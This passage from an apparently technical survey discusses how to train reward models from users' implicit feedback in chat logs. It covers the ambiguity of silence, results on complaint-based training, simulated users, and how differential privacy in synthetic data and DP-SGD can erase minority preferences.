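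The prompt in these pairs stops before the complaint, so a model trained on them can learn to apply one user's preference to everyone. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe, gets one with bacon, and then says it should be vegan. The pair teaches the model to prefer vegan recipes for everyone who asks about pasta. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a similar example and uses Gemini 3 Flash to keep only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question. The filter kept 47.9% of the feedback. It makes sense for a general chatbot, but it discards the feedback that depends most on the individual user.

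*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on WildChat conversations without building pairs. It uses ordinal regression, which places reactions on an ordered scale from worst to best. In the usual form of this method, the probability that a reaction is better than level k is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − t_k)),

where r(x, a) is the reward of answer a to query x and t_k is a cutoff that the model learns. A single answer and its reaction are enough for training.

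Effects that depend only on the query cancel under the Bradley–Terry model, but they don't cancel when the feedback is the user's next message. If people with tax questions complain more whatever the answer, the reward model will learn lower rewards for all answers about tax. A developer can still compare two answers to the same question, but scores for different questions may not be comparable. Some complaints are also unjustified, such as those about a chatbot that rightly refused a request.

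### The trouble with silence

Most answers get no clear reaction, and silence is hard to interpret. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers satisfy the user, that 5% of satisfied users say thanks, and that 30% of dissatisfied users complain. The log then contains 4 thanks, 6 complaints and 90 silences. Counting only the reactions gives an estimated satisfaction rate of 40%, while counting silence as approval gives 94%.

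Now suppose only 50 answers satisfy the user, but 8% of satisfied users say thanks and 12% of dissatisfied users complain. The log again contains 4 thanks, 6 complaints and 90 silences. Nobody can work out the true satisfaction rate from these counts without knowing how often each group reacts.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address this problem for clicks, copies and skips. Their method estimates which of four hidden groups each example belongs to, then uses these estimates to correct the reward model's training. They prove that the correction is unbiased and report accurate reward models on several datasets. As the two logs above show, any such correction needs information about who reacts, which the totals don't provide. Synthetic data would therefore have to preserve the cases where users didn't react, and what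 came before them, as carefully as the complaints.

### Whether the signal is too noisy to use

The 2025 study tested whether training on users' complaints improves a chatbot. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, on WildChat conversations in several ways. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the new answers, and GPT-4 scored the results on the 80 short, human-written questions in MT-Bench and on 500 longer requests from real users in WildBench.

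| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, encouraged or discouraged according to the reaction | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best score on the short questions and the worst on the real requests in WildBench. One explanation in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* is that WildBench requests already state exactly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. Praise was also unreliable, since many users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised the chatbot for answering requests it should have refused.

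Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is useful and that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, and asked a model to improve each answer, once with feedback on the error and once without. They then repeated the comparison with 1,000 real complaints. The last column of the table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, as judge, preferred the revision made with feedback when only that revision fixed the problem.

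| Problem | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted error | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaint | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaint | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are good evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The results for real complaints are much weaker evidence. A language model judged whether each revision fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24 for real complaints, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The test also favors the revision with feedback, because the model judged whether the revision did what the complaint requested. In some of the cases counted against the judge, the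 other answer may have been better.

Even so, the planted errors cast doubt on the model-judged win rate, which several of the earlier cases depend on. If a model judge often misses the improvements that only feedback makes possible, private synthetic data could preserve users' feedback without raising the win rate. Developers should therefore also test such data against users' own later reactions.

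### How far satisfaction depends on the person

For *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 Chinese speakers to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with a chatbot. After each conversation, the participants rated every answer from one to five, including answers they had not reacted to during the chat. Of the 8,060 rated answers, 6,799 (84%) received a four or five, which the benchmark counts as satisfied.

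The researchers then tested how well a language model could predict the ratings, with and without a summary of how the same person had rated answers in other kinds of tasks. The F1 score combines the share of dissatisfied ratings that a method finds with the share of its predictions of dissatisfaction that are correct.

| Method | Correlation with the user's ratings | F1 for dissatisfied ratings |
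|---|---|---|
| Best result from a judge without the user's history | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar past answer | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with a summary of the user's history | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Giving the judges the user's history clearly helps. Without it, they were hardly better than a rule that flags every answer as unsatisfactory, which would have an F1 of about 0.27 if the test answers had the same mix of ratings as the whole dataset. Even with the history, a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in ratings.

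Part of the improvement may come from how generously each person rates rather than what they like. Copying an old rating did nearly as well on correlation as the full method, which also adjusts its scores to match the user's past ratings. A generous rater gives two answers higher marks without changing which one they prefer. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that ratings depend on the person, but weaker evidence about how much people's preferences between answers differ. The participants were also mostly students.

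A user's history is hard to preserve in private synthetic data. A user-level privacy guarantee has to hide most of what distinguishes one person, and a synthetic session has no earlier sessions from the same user unless the generator also writes them.

### What a synthetic session has to keep

The shortest useful session contains a query, an answer, and the user's next message, which is the feedback. A generator trained on single messages receives the user's two messages as unrelated queries, so it can learn how often each one occurs but not that the second was a reaction to the answer.

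A reformulated query can completely hide the user's reaction to the previous answer if it is read without that answer. Suppose 1,000 users ask a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Half get an answer that recommends bleach, which damages wool, and half get one that recommends cold water and vinegar. Then 200 users type "remove red wine from wool carpet without bleach". On its own, this is an ordinary query from someone who doesn't want to use bleach, but its meaning for a reward model depends on which answer came before it.

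| First answer | Users | Asked again, case 1 | Asked again, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 500 | 190 | 100 |
| Cold water and vinegar | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |

In case 1, 38% of users who saw the bleach answer asked again, compared with 2% of the others, so the rewording is strong evidence against the bleach answer. In case 2, the rate is 20% for both answers, so the rewording provides no evidence about which was better. Both cases contain the same queries, with 1,000 copies of the original question and 200 of the rewording. A perfect generator of single queries would therefore produce the same data for both cases, even without privacy noise.

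Publishing the two queries as a linked pair, as with reworded queries in a search log, would not be enough either. Both cases contain 200 such pairs and differ only in the answer between the two queries.

### The privacy cost of a session

As in the earlier example of thirty chats, a guarantee for single messages weakens when one person writes several of them. The exact rule is called group privacy. Removing a user's k messages one at a time applies the definition of DP k times, which gives

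Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)),

where D′ is the dataset without any of that user's messages.

For a user with ten messages, a guarantee of ε = 2 per message therefore weakens to ε = 20. The factor by which one user can change a probability rises from about 7 to about 485 million. The allowance δ also grows, by a factor of about 76 million. If δ is one in a million for each message, the bound on δ for the whole session exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Accounting designed for the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD gives a smaller δ, but the protection is still not strong.

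A developer can instead treat the whole session as one record, so ε = 2 covers all ten messages. A million messages then make only 100,000 records. DP-SGD clips each session's gradient to the same maximum length it previously used for a single message, so the same noise is up to ten times as large relative to the total signal. If the user comes back for five sessions, the guarantee for all five together weakens to ε = 10. Covering everything one user contributed requires a user-level method, as in private reward learning.

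Shortening the sessions would help, but cutting off the end removes a lot of feedback. In the 34 WildChat conversations that the 2025 study labeled, keeping only the user's first four messages in each would lose 85 of the 165 messages with feedback.

A better option may be to keep one query, answer and reaction from each user. If the rule for choosing them depends only on that user's own messages, the choice causes no extra privacy loss, and ε = 2 covers everything the user contributes to training. The developer can also label the reactions before training, as long as the labeling model runs inside the company. But a reaction late in a conversation may make no sense without the earlier messages.

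### Private dialogue generation so far

No one seems to have published a test of whether synthetic chat sessions or chains of reformulated queries generated under DP preserve users' reactions. The DP-RFT experiment on WildChat described earlier measured how well the synthetic text helped a model predict the next token, and that score depends very little on whether a complaint fits the answer before it.

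The closest work on dialogue systems is an older paper, *Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation of Semantic Parsers* (Mireshghallah, Su and colleagues, 2022). It addresses the problem that developers who are not allowed to read users' requests cannot tell where their assistant is failing. The method first generates semantic parses, which are structured descriptions of what a user wants the assistant to do, and then writes a request for each parse, with DP covering the whole process. The synthetic text had a MAUVE score 2.5 times as high as that of earlier private methods, and training on it made a parser 8.5 percentage points more accurate when developers added a new feature.

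Generating the structure before the text could also work for feedback. A generator could first choose the kind of reaction, such as a correction or thanks, and then write a session to match. DP training preserves common patterns best, so "thank you" and "try again" would probably be preserved. Corrections that make sense only in response to a particular mistake are much rarer. The most important failure is therefore still possible, because the generator might write a realistic complaint about a mistake that the synthetic answer doesn't contain.

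### Simulated users

A developer could also generate only the first queries under DP and have a language model write the later user messages. This is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss, but the reactions come from the model rather than from real users.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested how realistic such reactions are. It used about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user sent at least four messages on one task. Seven simulated users then attempted the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. Six were general language models instructed to act as a human, and the seventh was UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. The last column of the table is roughly the percentage of simulated messages that would need a different feedback label to match the mix of labels in the real conversations.

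| User | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 to 412 | 25.4 to 27.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 to 2,102 | 27.3 to 27.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 to 524 | 45.3 to 45.4 |

The simulated users tended to give much more positive feedback, express more joy, and volunteer more about themselves than real people did. Their reactions would probably include too few complaints for training a reward model.

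Some of the extra praise may have been deserved, because many of the real users talked to weaker chatbots from 2023. But all seven simulated users talked to the same chatbot, and their feedback differed from real users' feedback by 7 to 45 points, so better answers cannot explain most of the gap. UserLM had an advantage because its training data included WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations.

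UserLM is the best guide to what private generation might achieve, because it learned from real logs without any privacy noise. It came close to the overall mix of feedback but was less accurate about how often each kind occurs in each subject. Across 16 subjects, from travel planning to mental health, its frequencies for each kind of feedback had an average correlation of 0.59 with the real ones, compared with 0.29 to 0.45 for the other simulated users. Training a reward model requires even finer detail, because the model has to learn which answers within a subject disappointed people.

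## Rare queries and minority preferences

A synthetic dataset can match the overall mix of feedback and still lose some users' preferences. For example, 3% of a chatbot's users might listen to its answers through a screen reader and prefer plain sentences to tables. They mostly ask the same questions as everyone else, so the synthetic data can include queries like theirs without reflecting this preference.

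Losing rare queries is a different problem from losing minority preferences, and sometimes a milder one. Someone who asks about a rare disease may want the same kind of answer as other medical users, in which case a reward model can learn that preference from the other users' feedback. But it needs feedback from screen-reader users to learn that they dislike tables.

If 3% of users have a different preference from the other 97%, a reward model that sees only the query and the answer will follow the majority even without privacy noise (ε = ∞), unless something in the query reveals who is asking. Privacy causes only the further drop in accuracy when the same method adds noise.

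### How small a group DP has to hide

Suppose an analyst searches a private release for a group's preference, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the group's records are absent. If the group has k people with one record each, then, ignoring δ, group privacy limits the test's success rate when the records are present to about e^(kε) × 5%. For ten people at ε = 0.1, the limit is 14%, so nobody can reliably detect the preference. For thirty people at ε = 0.1, or three people at ε = 1, the definition allows a success rate of up to about 95%.

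At ordinary values of ε, the definition of differential privacy therefore requires a method to hide only a handful of people. Practical methods lose much larger groups, for example when a query must reach a threshold of 140 searches to be published.

### Why DP-SGD is hardest on unusual examples

In the classic study, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with about 6,000 examples of most digits but only 500 eights. Without differential privacy, the network recognized 97% of eights and 99% of twos. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognized 98% of twos but only 77% of eights.

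A model predicts unusual examples badly, so they produce large gradients. During private training, the average gradient for eights, the rare digit, reached a length of 170 and was still 110 at the end, while the average for common digits fell from 23 to 11. DP-SGD clipped each example's gradient to a length of 1, which removed most of the extra influence on the model that the eights needed.

The noise then mattered more for the eights because there were few of them. A batch of 256 images contained two or three eights and about 28 of each other digit. Even if all the clipped gradients for a digit pointed the same way, they would add up to about 2.3 for eights and 28 for twos. The noise in any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the signal could be 35 times the noise for twos but only about three times for eights.

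Accuracy on eights was 93% with clipping alone and with noise alone, so most of the accuracy loss came from combining them. The large gradients outweighed the noise when they weren't clipped, and small steps in the right direction still added up when there was no noise. Training for longer did not close the gap.

The experiments on text are less clear. In one, a model was trained to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Differential privacy reduced accuracy much more for the smaller group. But to make the task easier, the researchers had tagged about 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed both the answer and the group, so the model may have mostly learned the emojis.

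In another experiment, models learned to predict the next word in Reddit posts by 80,000 users. Average accuracy was about 18% with or without DP training, but DP training lowered accuracy for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words and raised it for those with very small vocabularies. The DP model tended to predict the most popular words, which worked better for some users than for others. The noise was about 1% of the clipping limit, far too little for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the result shows how DP-style training can affect less common language but not how much accuracy is lost at a particular ε.

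### When synthetic data makes small groups larger

Privacy can also cause synthetic data to overrepresent a small group. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) tested three private generators on census, hospital and shopping records, among other data. With stronger privacy, PrivBayes made group sizes more equal, PATE-GAN usually made them less equal, and DP-WGAN had mixed effects.

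PrivBayes adds Laplace noise to counts and rounds negative results up to zero, which raises small counts on average. The same would happen to noisy click counts. With noise of scale 20, a page that nobody clicked would average ten clicks, while a page with 600 clicks would still average 600. The extra clicks would make unpopular pages look more popular but would contain no information about who liked them.

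Classifiers trained on the synthetic data usually lost more accuracy on small groups, or varied more from run to run, whether the generator had shrunk or enlarged those groups. A developer therefore can't tell whether the synthetic data preserves a minority's preferences by counting that group's records.

Ganev and colleagues also trained private classifiers directly on the census records to predict income. Privacy reduced accuracy more for women than for men only at ε = 0.1 or below when women made up half of the data, but at ε = 10 or below when they made up 5%, and at ε = 100 or below when they made up 1%. A value of ε that treats two large groups about equally may therefore be much worse for a small one.

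### Newer evidence from language models and surveys

These older experiments used small models, so the sizes of the losses may not apply to current language models. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) reports that research on the question has mainly concerned classifiers. In image generation, *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) found that underrepresented groups can lose more under DP but do not always, and that a group's results also vary with the visual attribute.

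The clipping problem appears in newer text generators. *ContinuousBench* attributes the loss of facts in private synthetic text to rare tokens, such as names and numbers, which tend to have large gradients. Clipping shrinks these gradients the most, so the generator learns style better than facts. In a chat log, the same process could preserve a user's annoyed tone but lose the name of the drug that the answer got wrong.

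The closest test on people's opinions comes from *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026). Its main experiments train language models to predict the typical answer to each question in the World Values Survey. The best private model used randomized response and was slightly more accurate than the non-private one, but at ε = 16, which is weak protection.

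This result reveals little about minorities because the researchers reduced everyone's answers to a median before adding noise. Suppose that on a four-point scale, 45% of people choose 1, 10% choose 2 and 45% choose 4. The median is 2, which 90% of people did not choose. The private model could predict this median perfectly without learning that the population was split.

A second experiment used sampled answers from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of opinions by country, and compared the models' answers with the real distribution. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.686 before training and 0.843 after training without privacy. With randomized response, it scored 0.836 at ε = 5 and 0.748 at ε = 1.

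With little privacy noise, the models gave the leading answer an average probability of 75%, compared with a target of 58%. Strong privacy lowered this to below 51%, and Qi and colleagues describe strong privacy as better at preserving diversity. But randomized response itself adds diversity. With four possible answers at ε = 1, an answer that 5% of people choose appears in 19% of the noisy labels, and an answer that nobody chooses appears in 17.5%. A developer can correct for the known flip rate, but a model trained on the uncorrected labels would learn variety that came mostly from the noise.

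### Preference groups that DPPrefSyn discards

DPPrefSyn trains a separate reward model for each group of similar comparisons, which should help minority preferences. But Gao and Yang discard any group with fewer than n/(K + 4) comparisons, where n is the size of the dataset and K is the number of groups. With their usual K = 5, the cutoff is one-ninth of the data.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Smallest group that gets a reward model |
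|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 14,167 | 1,575 |
| TL;DR | 92,858 | 10,318 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 17,867 |

If screen-reader users supplied 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, they would have supplied 4,824. DPPrefSyn would discard these comparisons if they formed their own group, even though a group on OpenAssistant needs only a third as many. They might not form their own group, because 3% of the comparisons have little influence on which directions the earlier PCA step keeps. If the clustering merged them into a larger group, the majority there could outweigh them.

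The cutoff exists because DP-SGD trains on four comparisons at a time. Each comparison in a small group comes up more often, so hiding it takes more noise, and the privacy calculation needs a minimum group size. However, the HH-RLHF cutoff could be much lower. At ε = 1, the noise multiplier (the noise divided by the clipping limit) was 0.81 for OpenAssistant and 0.62 for HH-RLHF. Lowering the HH-RLHF cutoff to OpenAssistant's 1,575 comparisons would take only about a third more noise, or slightly more because HH-RLHF has a smaller δ.

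Increasing the number of groups lowers the cutoff but does not solve the problem. To keep a group with 2% of the data, a developer would need K = 46, and the average group would then have only 2.2%. Any group slightly smaller than average would fall below the cutoff.

On OpenAssistant, Gao and Yang's win rate rose with the first three groups and stayed about the same with five or eight. But an overall win rate can't show which users benefited. If the win rate for 3% of users fell from 60% to 40%, the total would fall by only 0.6 points, less than the typical variation between runs. Gao and Yang also don't report how many groups the cutoff removed.

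They tested whether the groups match real differences in taste by simulating two types of annotator. For each public prompt, GPT-4 wrote one answer that a primary-school child could understand and one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The "child" type preferred the simple answers, and the "PhD" type preferred the advanced ones. The clustering separated the two types well, with 95.6% of one group coming from the PhD type and 93.1% of the other from the child type.

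The test was easy because the two types wanted opposite things and the answers differed sharply in style. Gao and Yang also ran the clustering without privacy noise. The result is good evidence that the embeddings can represent an obvious difference in taste, but not that the full method preserves a minority's preference. With two groups, the cutoff would be one-sixth of the data, so a type that supplied 10% of the comparisons would get no reward model even if the clustering identified it perfectly.

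### Ways to protect small groups

More data should help small groups if the method adds a fixed amount of noise. If a log grows tenfold and screen-reader users remain 3% of it, their number also grows tenfold while the noise stays about the same. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested part of this by varying the number of examples of the digit eight. The private model could not learn the digit from 50 examples but did better with more. Adding examples also raised the digit's share of the data, so the test does not isolate the benefit of a larger log. More data would not help a group below DPPrefSyn's cutoff, because the cutoff grows with the dataset.

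Public data could cover small groups without using the privacy budget. Gao and Yang found that increasing the public prompts from 5,000 to 52,000 raised the overall win rate from 9.44% to 11.85%, but they did not measure the effect on small groups. More prompts also can't replace a missing reward model. Training one for screen-reader users would require public comparisons from other screen-reader users, and a developer would have to assume that those people share the private users' tastes.

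A company could instead reserve some of its privacy budget for small groups. DPPrefSyn already uses the full reward-model budget for every group, so favoring a minority would mean giving it a larger ε, and thus weaker privacy protection. In the central model of DP, the error due to privacy noise is roughly proportional to 1/(nε), so a group one-tenth the size needs ten times the ε for the same error. Counting the group's records several times weakens their protection similarly, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that DP-SGD's usual privacy calculation does not allow it.

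*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) tested separate models for each group, though not on preference data. The separate models generally reduced the differences between groups. With strong privacy, however, they made the data less useful and put the minority at a disadvantage when the groups differed in size. Noise was larger relative to the smaller group's data, and each model had to learn the patterns the groups shared from fewer records. Another approach is to change DP-SGD itself, as in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020).

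Some researchers think a private method should hide rare data more thoroughly than DP requires. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* points out that DP still allows synthetic text to resemble one person's unusual text. Its method therefore drops every cluster of similar texts that has too few members, to try to avoid producing anything close to a text with too few neighbors among the embeddings. The paper reports that on four datasets the results were about as useful overall as those of a leading centralized method, but an overall measure can miss losses for small groups.

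There is a strong case for hiding a preference that only three users share, because revealing it could identify them. The case is much weaker when thousands of screen-reader users share a preference. Their complaints may be worded unusually, but a company could hide the wording and still publish a noisy count of how many users asked for answers without tables. The noise would barely change a count that large, but the company would have to think of the category in advance or find it with a privacy-preserving method.

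If a method sacrifices rare data for privacy, developers should check that this makes the people the data came from safer. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) includes such tests, which check whether records with rare labels can be identified as part of a generator's training data.
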